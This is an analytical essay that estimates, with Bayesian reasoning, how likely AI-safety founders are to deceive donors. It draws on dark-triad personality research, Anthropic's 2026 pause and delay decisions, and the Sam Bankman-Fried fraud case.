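*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 independent samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. These were ordinary people with higher or lower scores, and hardly any of them would have met a clinical definition. Newspapers have reported that one chief executive in five is a psychopath, but Marcus Credé, one of the three researchers, told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" of executive suites full of psychopaths.

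The details make the finding harder to apply to founders. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad, Big Five, and Leadership Intention* notes that the link held for the number of leadership positions a person had occupied, but not for colleagues' ratings of who led informally. Such people may be better at getting appointed than at getting others to follow them. A founder doesn't need to be appointed but does need followers, at least at first. Landay and Harms also wrote, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that employees "really, really disliked" such bosses. That ought to be a handicap in a small charity where staff work partly for a sense of purpose.

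Similarly, *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders, largely because they tend to be extraverts. They also rated their own leadership more highly than other people rated it.

There is almost no evidence about the leaders of nonprofits. The psychologist Kevin Dutton put a questionnaire online, and 5,400 people answered it and gave their occupation. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, charity workers and accountants were among the ten occupations with the lowest psychopathy scores in Britain, and company chief executives and priests were among the ten with the highest. A charity's founder is both a charity worker and a chief executive, so the ranking doesn't show which group founders resemble. The participants were also self-selected, which makes the ranking unreliable as an estimate.

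There is better evidence that dark traits and a display of virtue can go together. Jochen Gebauer and colleagues (2012) described "communal narcissists", who satisfy narcissistic wishes for admiration and power by seeing themselves as exceptionally caring. Their scale includes the statement that one will be famous for one's good deeds. Such people sincerely believe in their own goodness, so they are closer to the self-deceived founder than to Dr Evil. Ekin Ok and colleagues (2021) found that people who often tell others both that they have suffered and that they are morally good scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, the readiness to use others as tools. This result applies only loosely to AI-safety founders, who usually present themselves as protectors rather than victims. Both studies show that talking about doing good does not rule out dark traits, but not that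 most people who talk this way have them.

### Malevolent people in power

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) gives the fullest argument for worrying about personality in connection with AI. It defines malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann argue that such people often reach the highest positions, citing Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who they say all showed these traits and who presided over some of the worst atrocities on record. Someone similar in charge of a very powerful AI might ignore warning signs, be more willing to make threats and carry them out, or set up a regime that nobody could ever end. They propose research into tests of malevolence that a clever person cannot cheat, so that institutions could screen candidates for the most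 powerful positions much as governments already screen people for top-secret clearance.

Althaus and Baumann raise most of the obvious objections themselves. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good, which would produce the correlation by itself. Political chaos helps ruthless people gain power and also causes atrocities directly. They grant that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than individual personalities. Their best reply is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less damage.

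They also argue that psychologists study the psychopaths they can find, who are mostly in prison or in treatment. A malevolent person with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist, is seldom convicted and may pose as a selfless visionary. Many of Hitler's and Stalin's opponents misjudged them even once they were in power; Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. If this is right, the published rates could miss the people who matter most, but no survey could show that such people are rare. The argument is therefore a reason for wide error bars rather than a higher estimate.

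Later work has mostly tried to measure how common these traits are. Morten Moshagen and colleagues have published the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a short questionnaire on dark traits. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. In 2022, Maier and colleagues surveyed German candidates for state parliaments, who scored half a point or more above German students on a five-point scale of the same general trait. These figures suggest that malevolence is not limited to a few extreme people, though agreeing with a lurid statement in a questionnaire is very different from hurting someone.

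Some critics object to the focus on personality because some of the people who could do the most harm with AI may have ordinary personality scores and be driven by fanaticism or a refusal to forgive. Others think incentives explain more than character does. They point out that colonial empires lasted as long as they were profitable, whoever ran them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, it rates the problem "sometimes recommended" and says it knows of fewer good openings for work on this problem than on its top priorities.

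### A trait score and a plan to deceive

All these figures describe personality traits, but the "Dr Evil" hypothesis is about a plan. A callous person may run an honest charity because the work is interesting or brings praise, and many embezzlers are affectionate people who steal because they are in debt.

The traits do predict some misconduct. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy together explained a moderate share of the differences in harmful behaviour at work. Such behaviour includes theft and bullying, which need no long-term plan. A founder who means to deceive donors for ten years needs patience, but most psychopathy scales count impulsiveness as part of the trait. Althaus and Baumann therefore worry most about people who combine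 cruelty and manipulation with good self-control. The usual total score can't reliably identify such people, because a reckless person and a coldly strategic one can score the same.

### What fraud cases can and cannot supply

A donor who finds personality traits too far removed from conduct might start from recorded dishonesty instead. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Nonprofits were the victims in 10 per cent of them, with a median loss of $69,000, the lowest of any type of organisation. Across all types, frauds by owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for those by ordinary staff.

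In these cases, people misused the resources of the organisation that employed them. That definition would cover a founder who quietly emptied the reserves, but it is a poor fit for a charity that exists to deceive its donors, where insiders would also be unlikely to call in an examiner.

Regulators do find sham charities. In May 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission, with all fifty states and the District of Columbia, filed a complaint against four linked cancer charities, the oldest of which, the Cancer Fund of America, dated from the 1980s. The complaint called them shams that had taken more than $187 million from donors between 2008 and 2012. It alleged that the people running them hired relatives and friends and spent donations on cars, cruises, university fees and dating-site memberships, while professional fundraisers often kept 85 per cent or more of each gift. Under a settlement the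 following year, the last two charities closed and the Cancer Fund's founder accepted a ban on managing charitable assets. The case shows that a founder can collect very large sums for many years in the name of a cause few people would question, but it involved ordinary greed and required no unusual technical or political ambition.

Neither the ACFE cases nor the cancer charities show how common deceptive founders are. Fortune (2026) reported that there is no clear data on how common nonprofit fraud is, or how it compares with fraud in companies and government agencies. ACFE says that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measured because fraud involves concealment. Its often-quoted figure of 5 per cent of revenue lost to fraud is an estimate by its members, and it measures money rather than the share of people who are dishonest.

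The arithmetic shows how little a count of detected cases reveals:

share of charities caught = share that are crooked × chance of catching a crooked one

Suppose that investigators expose 10 crooked charities among 1,000. If they catch half of those that exist, 2 per cent of the charities are crooked, but if they catch only one in twenty, 20 per cent are. We can't estimate the true share without knowing the detection rate, which a clever founder works hard to keep low. The ACFE figures are also selective, because they include only cases that examiners investigated and chose to submit. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to AI safety, of fraud in 2023, but one case is very weak evidence of how common fraud is among other people in the field.

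### From a disposition to a starting probability

With no measured rate, the honest course is to guess the ingredients separately and see how much the answer depends on them. Let *p* be the share of all people with the relevant disposition, meaning a settled willingness to deceive others on a large scale for private ends. Let *k* be how many times as likely they are as other people to found an AI-safety organisation. Then:

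share of founders with the disposition = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 1 per cent and *k* is 2, one person in 100 has the disposition and counts double, so the share is 2 in 101, or about 2 per cent. This is the odds rule from the 2010 debate. Founding the organisation is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which moves the odds from 1:99 to 2:99. A donor who has already included the founding in *k* would be double-counting if they held it against the founder again.

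| Share of all people with the disposition | Half as likely to found (*k* = 0.5) | Equally likely (*k* = 1) | Twice as likely (*k* = 2) | Ten times as likely (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 4.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 32% |

The bottom row uses the pooled estimate for psychopathy, which is almost certainly too high for this purpose, since most people who score above a questionnaire's threshold never plan a large deception. The right-hand column assumes that deceptive people are very strongly drawn to this one occupation. Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic people are only slightly more likely to become leaders, which does not support a tenfold effect, though their samples did not consist of founders of organisations that might control a powerful technology.

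Guesses about *k* should depend on when the founder started and what kind of organisation it is. In 2000, when the work brought little pay and much ridicule, *k* may well have been below 1, except among people who already believed that whoever built a powerful enough AI would control the future. Since then the field has gained money, access to ministers and public attention, all of which should raise *k*. The starting guess should be higher for the founder of a leading developer, who stands to gain most, than for the founder of a group that publishes papers on evaluation methods. Idealistic colleagues, dull work and the risk of exposure all lower *k*.

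The number of deceptive founders depends on conduct as well as disposition. If 200 of 10,000 founders have the disposition, and one in five of them deceives donors about the organisation's purpose, that makes 40 deceptive founders. If one in a hundred of the other 9,800 does the same, out of need or temptation or because a small lie grew, that adds 98. On these invented figures, 1.4 per cent of founders are deceptive, and about seven in ten of those don't have the disposition. A donor who looked only for psychopaths would miss most of the deception. The estimate also leaves out self-deceived founders, who are surely far more numerous and for whom nobody has even a rough rate.

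Even if few founders are deceptive, a large field can be quite likely to include at least one. If 2 per cent of founders have the disposition and there are 100 organisations with one founder each, the chance that at least one has it is 87 per cent. For five leading developers, the chance is about 10 per cent. So an official who writes rules for the whole field should plan for such a person, while a donor looking at one charity should start by assuming that its founder is very unlikely to be one.

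The same low rate makes screening unreliable, even if somebody invents the test that Althaus and Baumann hope for. Suppose the test identifies 90 per cent of people with the disposition and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. Among the 10,000 founders, it would flag 180 of the 200 who have the disposition and 980 of the 9,800 who don't. A board that dismissed every flagged founder would dismiss more than five people without the disposition for each one who had it.

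## Which words and actions are evidence of sincerity

A donor who gives an unknown founder a 2 per cent chance of being deceptive can improve on that estimate only by learning about that particular founder. Each word or action the donor learns about multiplies the odds of deception by its likelihood ratio. The donor therefore has to estimate both how often a deceptive founder would say or do the same thing and how often a sincere one would, but people often estimate only the first.

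In an invented case, a donor starts with a 2 per cent probability that a founder is deceptive, which is odds of 1 to 49. The donor then learns that, before starting the organisation, the founder turned down an equally interesting, better-paid job. If 30 per cent of sincere founders and 10 per cent of deceptive ones would have such a refusal in their past, the odds of deception fall to 1 to 147. A year later the donor hears a credible report that the founder misled the board. Some sincere founders also mislead their boards, and some reports are wrong, so suppose that 5 per cent of sincere founders and 30 per cent of deceptive ones would attract such a report. The odds of deception then rise to 6 to 147.

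| What the donor learns | Chance if deceptive | Chance if sincere | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 2% |
| The founder refused a good job | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 0.7% |
| The founder reportedly misled the board | 30% | 5% | 6 | 3.9% |

Even after the report, about 24 in 25 founders with this record are not deceptive about the organisation's purpose. The report still has to be dealt with, because a founder who misleads the board is a problem whatever the motive.

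The answer depends heavily on the guesses. If a sincere founder is only 1.2 times as likely as a malicious one to refuse the job, the final figure is 9.3 per cent. Donors can also go wrong by multiplying evidence that isn't independent. Three refusals don't cut the odds by a factor of 27, because whatever explains one (devotion, a long plan, a dislike of having a boss) probably explains the other two. The calculation also leaves out self-deceived founders, who would refuse about as often as sincere ones.

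### Four tests of Yudkowsky's sincerity

The August 2010 thread about the Singularity Institute includes an early attempt to find this kind of evidence. XiXiDu, a donor, described half in jest a "little crazy conspiracy theory" in which Yudkowsky had fooled a group of nonconformists into donating to support him, and said he might give even more if it were true. NihilCredo had had the same thought and wondered whether any realistic evidence could settle the matter either way.

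RHollerith, a commenter who had followed Yudkowsky's career for ten years, mostly online, put a probability of 0.96 on altruism having led Yudkowsky to AI, rather than being an excuse for getting paid to theorise about it. RHollerith thought deliberate deception of donors too unlikely to be worth discussing, so the other 4 per cent mostly covered the possibility that Yudkowsky was deceiving himself. RHollerith was much less sure what Yudkowsky would do if helping people meant lasting infamy or total obscurity.

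A probability of 0.96 is odds of 24 to 1, so a reader who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would need evidence 24 times as probable under real altruism as under rationalisation. Reading someone's posts for ten years can hardly provide that evidence, because a person who has convinced himself that he is altruistic writes much the same posts. The estimate makes sense only if the reader already thought rationalisation was rare, and research on self-deception gives little reason to think so.

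NihilCredo replied that Yudkowsky would say the same things whether he was honest, lying or somewhere in between, and asked if he had ever made an embarrassing or self-damaging admission with no motive except honesty. Another commenter remembered several. But Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular on the site, objected that Yudkowsky could have foreseen the question and made one or two as cover.

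NihilCredo conceded too quickly to Wei Dai's objection. Wei Dai is right that an admission isn't proof of sincerity, but it can still be evidence. Suppose that one in ten deceptive founders is farsighted enough to plant an admission, that the other nine never make one, and that half of sincere founders do. An admission is then five times as likely from a sincere founder, and it lowers the probability of deception from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The admission still doesn't settle the matter, because on these numbers any deceptive founder who makes one is farsighted.

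The content of an admission matters too. Admitting a youthful mistake is easy and can make a person more likeable. In the December thread, someone vouched for the Institute's honesty partly because a staff member, asked whether it duplicated the work of the Future of Humanity Institute, had described the one time both presented a paper on the same topic. A fraudster would probably have been willing to say that too. The suspicion was that Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger, so an admission is better evidence of sincerity if it makes the danger look smaller or the Institute less deserving of money. A staff member said in the same thread that she often advised donors to compare the two institutes. If she did, that was stronger evidence than confessing errors, because it could send a donation elsewhere. A donor could have checked her claim by asking other donors what she had told them.

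After giving up on words, NihilCredo proposed a test of conduct. Suppose that before the Institute existed, Yudkowsky had turned down an equally interesting job in AI research, with the same perks, because he thought making AI safe was more important. That would be good evidence against the dream-job hypothesis, since someone who wanted a dream job would have accepted. But the test can't detect a founder who wants control of a powerful AI. He would also refuse, perhaps more readily than a sincere person who was happy to work under someone else.

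Nobody in the thread knew of any such offer. That is very weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had never attended high school and was unlikely to be recruited by an AI laboratory. Even if the test is sound, a donor can't use it to judge most founders, because they never receive such an offer.

RHollerith preferred to look at what a person can stay motivated to do. Yudkowsky had spent two years writing long educational posts about rationality, and RHollerith thought nobody could voluntarily work so hard for so long without getting some deep satisfaction from it. Curiosity and reputation did not seem enough to explain this, so RHollerith inferred that Yudkowsky enjoyed making readers understand something, which is a friendly impulse. If Yudkowsky had that impulse at 27, RHollerith reasoned, he probably had it as a teenager, when he chose his career. RHollerith admitted that some of this was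 not settled science.

NihilCredo answered that the dream-job story *assumes* Yudkowsky loves writing about rationality, so we would expect the two years of writing if the story were true. The reply is right, though the hard work counts against some versions of the hypothesis. An idle fraud who wanted only the salary would have written far less. But many ambitious people have worked for decades to gain power, so a patient malicious founder would presumably manage two years.

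### What a donor learns from meeting the founder

Many donors and board members trust their own reading of a person over any of this. The studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled give a measure of how accurate such readings are. People in those studies told lies from truths correctly 54 per cent of the time. They leaned towards belief, correctly accepting 61 per cent of truthful statements but catching only 47 per cent of lies.

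A liar therefore seems honest 53 per cent of the time, and a truthful person 61 per cent of the time. A donor who leaves a meeting convinced that the founder was honest should lower the 2 per cent estimate to about 1.7 per cent, while one convinced that the founder was lying should raise it to about 2.4 per cent. Both changes are too small to affect a decision.

Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. In *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006), Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer combined studies of police officers, judges, psychologists and others whose work involves catching liars, and found that they did hardly better than students. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues studied how people catch lies outside the laboratory by asking students to recall a lie they had uncovered. The students had usually relied on what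 other people told them, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie, and hardly ever on the liar's manner alone. The study doesn't show how many lies the students missed, but it suggests that a donor with two hours to investigate a founder should spend them telephoning former colleagues.

### When a sacrifice is convincing

NihilCredo's refused job is a costly signal, an idea from economics. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how employers could learn something about applicants from their degrees, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as studying was harder for less able people.

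For a founder the condition is simple. Let *c* be what the sacrifice costs a pretender, *g* the value of the prize the pretender is after, and *p* the amount by which the sacrifice improves the chance of winning it. The sacrifice deters the pretender only if:

*c* > *p* × *g*

Suppose a founder gives up $2 million in pay. If a pretender thinks that being trusted will bring a 1 per cent chance of $1 billion, that chance is worth $10 million on average, so only a sacrifice of more than $10 million would deter them. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would be worth $1 million, and having to give up $2 million would be more than enough to deter them. So a sacrifice that was good evidence of sincerity in 2000, when hardly anyone expected AI to make founders rich, can be poor evidence at a leading developer now.

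The calculation is based on a pretender who judges a gamble by its average payoff. Most people would rather have $2 million for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a billion. The sacrifice screens out pretenders who think like that, but unfortunately it lets through those who are willing to gamble.

A modest salary may not be much of a sacrifice. In the December 2010 thread, Carl Shulman said he could have had a more lucrative career but doubted that giving it up to work on these problems was a sacrifice. He reasoned that extra money adds little to life in a rich country and that capable people can easily earn more later, while the work brought him interesting company and a meaningful project. Donors could apply the same reasoning to most of the well-educated people who work for AI-safety organisations.

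A better signal is for the founder to give independent people the power to appoint directors, in a form the founder can't reverse. A founder who wants to get the work done loses little by this, but one who wants control loses nearly everything. (Anthropic has a trust with a role in choosing its directors, though how much power it really has is a separate question.) Suppose that 20 per cent of sincere founders would sign such a document, and 2 per cent of deceptive ones. If a donor starts with a 2 per cent chance that a founder is deceptive, signing lowers it to 0.2 per cent. Refusing raises it only to 2.4 per cent, because most sincere founders refuse too. They may fear that a careless board will ruin the work, or their lawyers may have advised against signing. A donor can therefore take a real surrender of control as strong evidence of sincerity without suspecting every founder who keeps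 control.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A leading developer's conduct is harder to interpret than these examples, because the same action often serves both its commercial interest and its stated mission. Anthropic is the obvious case, since it has staked more of its reputation on safety than its rivals have. In the past year it has dropped a costly promise and announced a costly act.

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says the company weakened the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic has explained why it opposes pausing alone. In a public statement, it said a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories joined and credibly showed that they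 had slowed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he thinks it can be built safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes.

One defender put the reasoning into numbers in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when somebody else does, Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by stopping alone. The logic is sound if the numbers are right. But a sincere founder who believed them would drop the promise, and so would a deceptive founder who had never meant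 to keep it, so dropping it is only weak evidence of which kind a founder is (the likelihood ratio is not far above 1).

Self-deception is a more serious possibility here. The conclusion depends on the 20-point gap, and people who have spent years building a company are poor judges of how much worse the world would be without it. Self-deceived founders repeatedly decide close questions in their own favor, and this decision fits that pattern. One such decision doesn't prove self-deception, but a board or an investor could keep a list of them.

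The episode also makes Anthropic's future promises less valuable as evidence. A company can easily make a commitment that it can cancel when keeping it becomes too difficult, so the old policy was weaker evidence of sincerity than it seemed at the time. Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it changed its mind is weaker still, because it depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't observe.

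### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, Nate Soares, who is president of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

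The thousand signatures amount to far fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence, because most of the signatories are outsiders who had read the same public documents. Multiplying their opinions together as if they were independent would repeat the mistake of the donor with three refused jobs. Some signatories also founded or ran technology firms, which gives them an interest in a rival's reputation. A company that calls itself careful while building something it calls dangerous would attract a protest like this even if its founders were sincere. The statement's value as evidence therefore depends mostly on its factual charges. The Center for AI Safety makes three: that Anthropic promotes self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning of it, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Readers can check these against the share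 prospectus, the successive versions of the policy and the company's lobbying record.

People who have worked inside the company know more about it than outsiders do. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months. A resignation is better evidence than a signature because the person gives something up, though someone can resign over strategy without thinking the boss is a liar.

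None of the charges is an accusation of secret malice. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signatories all fear any firm that convinces itself that its dominance would benefit everyone. This describes self-deception almost exactly. The wording about branding sounds more like a charge of deliberate deception, and the statement doesn't make clear which is meant.

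### The six-week delay

Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it follows human intentions and values. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (also quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

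Whether the delay was a costly signal depends on what Anthropic's leaders expected to lose by it. The most visible effect was a gain. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, which is about $105 billion on the $1.5 trillion valuation set by the share sale. The rise suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a great sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the delay was a trick to raise the price. Investors were also reacting to everything else in a long essay, and perhaps to weekend rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking, and Amodei could not have known how they would react.

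A purely selfish company would also want better security, since a thief who copied the weights would be stealing its most valuable property. One LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs, when its computers would have been refining an existing model anyway. Another replied that lying about this so publicly would be reckless, because an employee would expose it. That is a fair argument against an outright lie, but a much weaker one against the possibility that Anthropic chose a convenient date.

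The delay will do little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran it through a model of AI progress and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. In his essay, Amodei also announced a more significant experiment, in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next. If Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland estimates that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence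 by 37 days.

These forecasts measure what the public gains from the delay, but the strength of the delay as evidence of sincerity depends on what the company loses by waiting. A company could lose a lot without benefiting the public. In this case, the benefit is small because the company can continue its research during the delay, which is also a reason to think it gives up little of its lead.

The transfer of staff is more convincing. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical people to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. That must set the company back in a race measured in months, and it will keep doing so after January. Outsiders can't easily confirm who does what inside the company, but evaluators working there could, and that sort of check would turn an announcement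 into evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for something similar after an earlier round of slowdowns, when he told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Amodei also claims, in the November essay, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The same essay gives a reason to be careful with such claims. His strategy, the "Race to the Top", is to give companies a commercial reason to act responsibly. When a recruit joins because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. If this works, it is good for everyone, but a practice that wins staff and customers is no longer a sacrifice, and a selfish company would adopt it too. So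 as the strategy succeeds, Anthropic's good behavior becomes weaker evidence about its motives.

Early conduct is more informative because the rewards were smaller. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, which is strong evidence that he did not take up safety as a brand for the share sale. It cannot show whether power has since changed him. One commenter on the delay expected Amodei to keep his word unless AI was within months of superintelligence, since breaking it sooner would lose trust for little gain. The commenter meant this as reassurance, but a patient pretender would also keep his word until then.

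### Whether gathering influence is a bad sign

Suspicious observers often count it against a founder when the organisation keeps gaining money, allies and access to ministers, which they see as the opposite of sacrifice. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the whole AI-safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its worries, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and models from general release. Ngo did not conclude that its members are selfish, since people who care about results and believe that time is short will also seek power to get things done. He argued that outsiders can't tell how far to trust the members' stated motives when those motives lead to the same actions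 as ambition.

The likelihood ratio of gathering influence is close to 1, because malicious, self-deceived and sincere founders all need money and allies to keep an organisation running. Some readers disputed Ngo's claim that AI-safety groups seek power more than other movements do. One thought the claim rested on impressions and said environmentalism was at least as power-seeking. Others pointed out that Ngo's own employer was seeking far more power than the people he was criticising, and he added a disclosure to the post. Neither objection changes the likelihood ratio, which would be close to 1 even if AI-safety groups were no more power-seeking than anyone else.

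A later exchange in the same discussion suggests looking instead at who would hold the power. One reader said that MIRI's plan had until recently been, more or less, to build a godlike AI and take over the world with it. Another called this grossly inaccurate, because MIRI had only wanted an AI just powerful enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. A critic answered that even this would be an extraordinary power grab by normal standards, since a private group that tried it would have to defy governments, including its own. The reply was that someone who urges the US government to stop others from building dangerous AI hardly gains power by doing so, while someone who plans to stop them personally is seeking power.

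A donor learns little from how much influence a founder gains, and more from who ends up holding it. Suppose a founder has a chance to strengthen a public regulator at the organisation's expense, and that 40 per cent of sincere founders would take it, compared with 10 per cent of deceptive ones. If the founder takes it, the probability that they are deceptive falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

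Ngo also observed that societies don wait to establish people's motives before defending themselves against those who gather power, and he thought this sensible because arguments are so often excuses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes this attitude to Amodei. He wants readers to take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power, which they could do without deciding whether he is sincere. Ngo expected the need for such defences to grow. He argued that as more people realise what control of AI might be worth, the struggle for it will attract people who are extremely good at winning power. If he is right, the 2 per cent starting figure will be too low for later founders.

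## Sam Bankman-Fried and the signals his supporters trusted

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a cryptocurrency exchange and paid for AI-safety work, but he never ran an AI-safety charity. Because a jury found that he committed fraud, a reader can review what his supporters knew at the time and ask which parts of it were evidence. The ways they judged his character and the reasons they gave for ignoring complaints apply to any founder, but the way the fraud ended doesn't apply to a research charity. An exchange holds its customers' money, so a shortfall becomes obvious when enough of them try to withdraw it at once. Donors to a charity don't withdraw their gifts, so a deceptive founder there could carry on for much longer.

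### From "earning to give" to prison

Bankman-Fried came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reasoning to do the most good and whose members have funded much of AI safety. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2013, he met the philosopher Will MacAskill, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, persuaded him to take a highly paid job in finance and give the money away, which the movement calls "earning to give".

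In 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre, started the trading firm Alameda Research, planning to donate half its profits. Its first money came from within the movement. One donor invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, lent the firm $110 million worth of cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried opened the exchange, FTX, in 2019.

As FTX grew, Bankman-Fried promised to give away nearly everything he earned, and in June 2022 he signed the Giving Pledge, a commitment by billionaires to donate most of their wealth. Magazine profiles described his shorts, his uncombed hair, the beanbag he slept on and his Toyota Corolla. He also lived in a Bahamas penthouse that cost about $30 million, though he shared it with colleagues.

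Bankman-Fried's main grantmaking fund, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with AI among its top interests. It gave more than $160 million in under nine months, according to TIME. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX that year. The Alignment Research Center, which studied how to make AI systems reliably honest, received $1.25 million and later said it would return the money. In April 2022 Bankman-Fried also led an investment round in Anthropic, supplying about $500 million of the $580 million raised.

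On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. At the sentencing in 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister (2026) in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

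A federal appeals court upheld all of this on 12 June 2026. Two months earlier, Kaplan had refused a separate request for a new trial, and in the week of the ruling Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reported that the government's response was due by 16 November and that there was no date yet for a decision on whether to hear the case.

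His defenders point out that most customers have got their money back. By the summer of 2026 the bankruptcy estate had paid 105 per cent of customers' allowed claims, partly by selling the Anthropic shares. The estate valued those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers who had held cryptocurrency missed the later rise. The appeals court considered the repayments irrelevant. Parker (2026) wrote for the court in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* that the fraud was complete when the money moved to Alameda, however strongly Bankman-Fried believed he could return it.

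### What supporters could see and what was hidden

| In view before November 2022 | Hidden until the collapse or the trial |
|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, its largest customer | Code in FTX let Alameda draw up to $65 billion from the exchange |
| He said publicly that customers' money was safe | Some customers' deposits went into Alameda's bank account |
| FTX reported fast-growing revenue and had outside auditors | An engineer backdated and falsified revenue figures on his instructions |
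| Alameda borrowed heavily from professional lenders | Alameda sent a lender a false balance sheet |
| He and his colleagues gave large sums to politicians | Customers' money paid for donations made in other people's names |
| He dressed plainly and drove a cheap car | He had chosen the car for its effect on his image, by one colleague's account |
| Half of Alameda's staff left in 2018 (known within the movement) | The departing managers had accused him in writing of lying |

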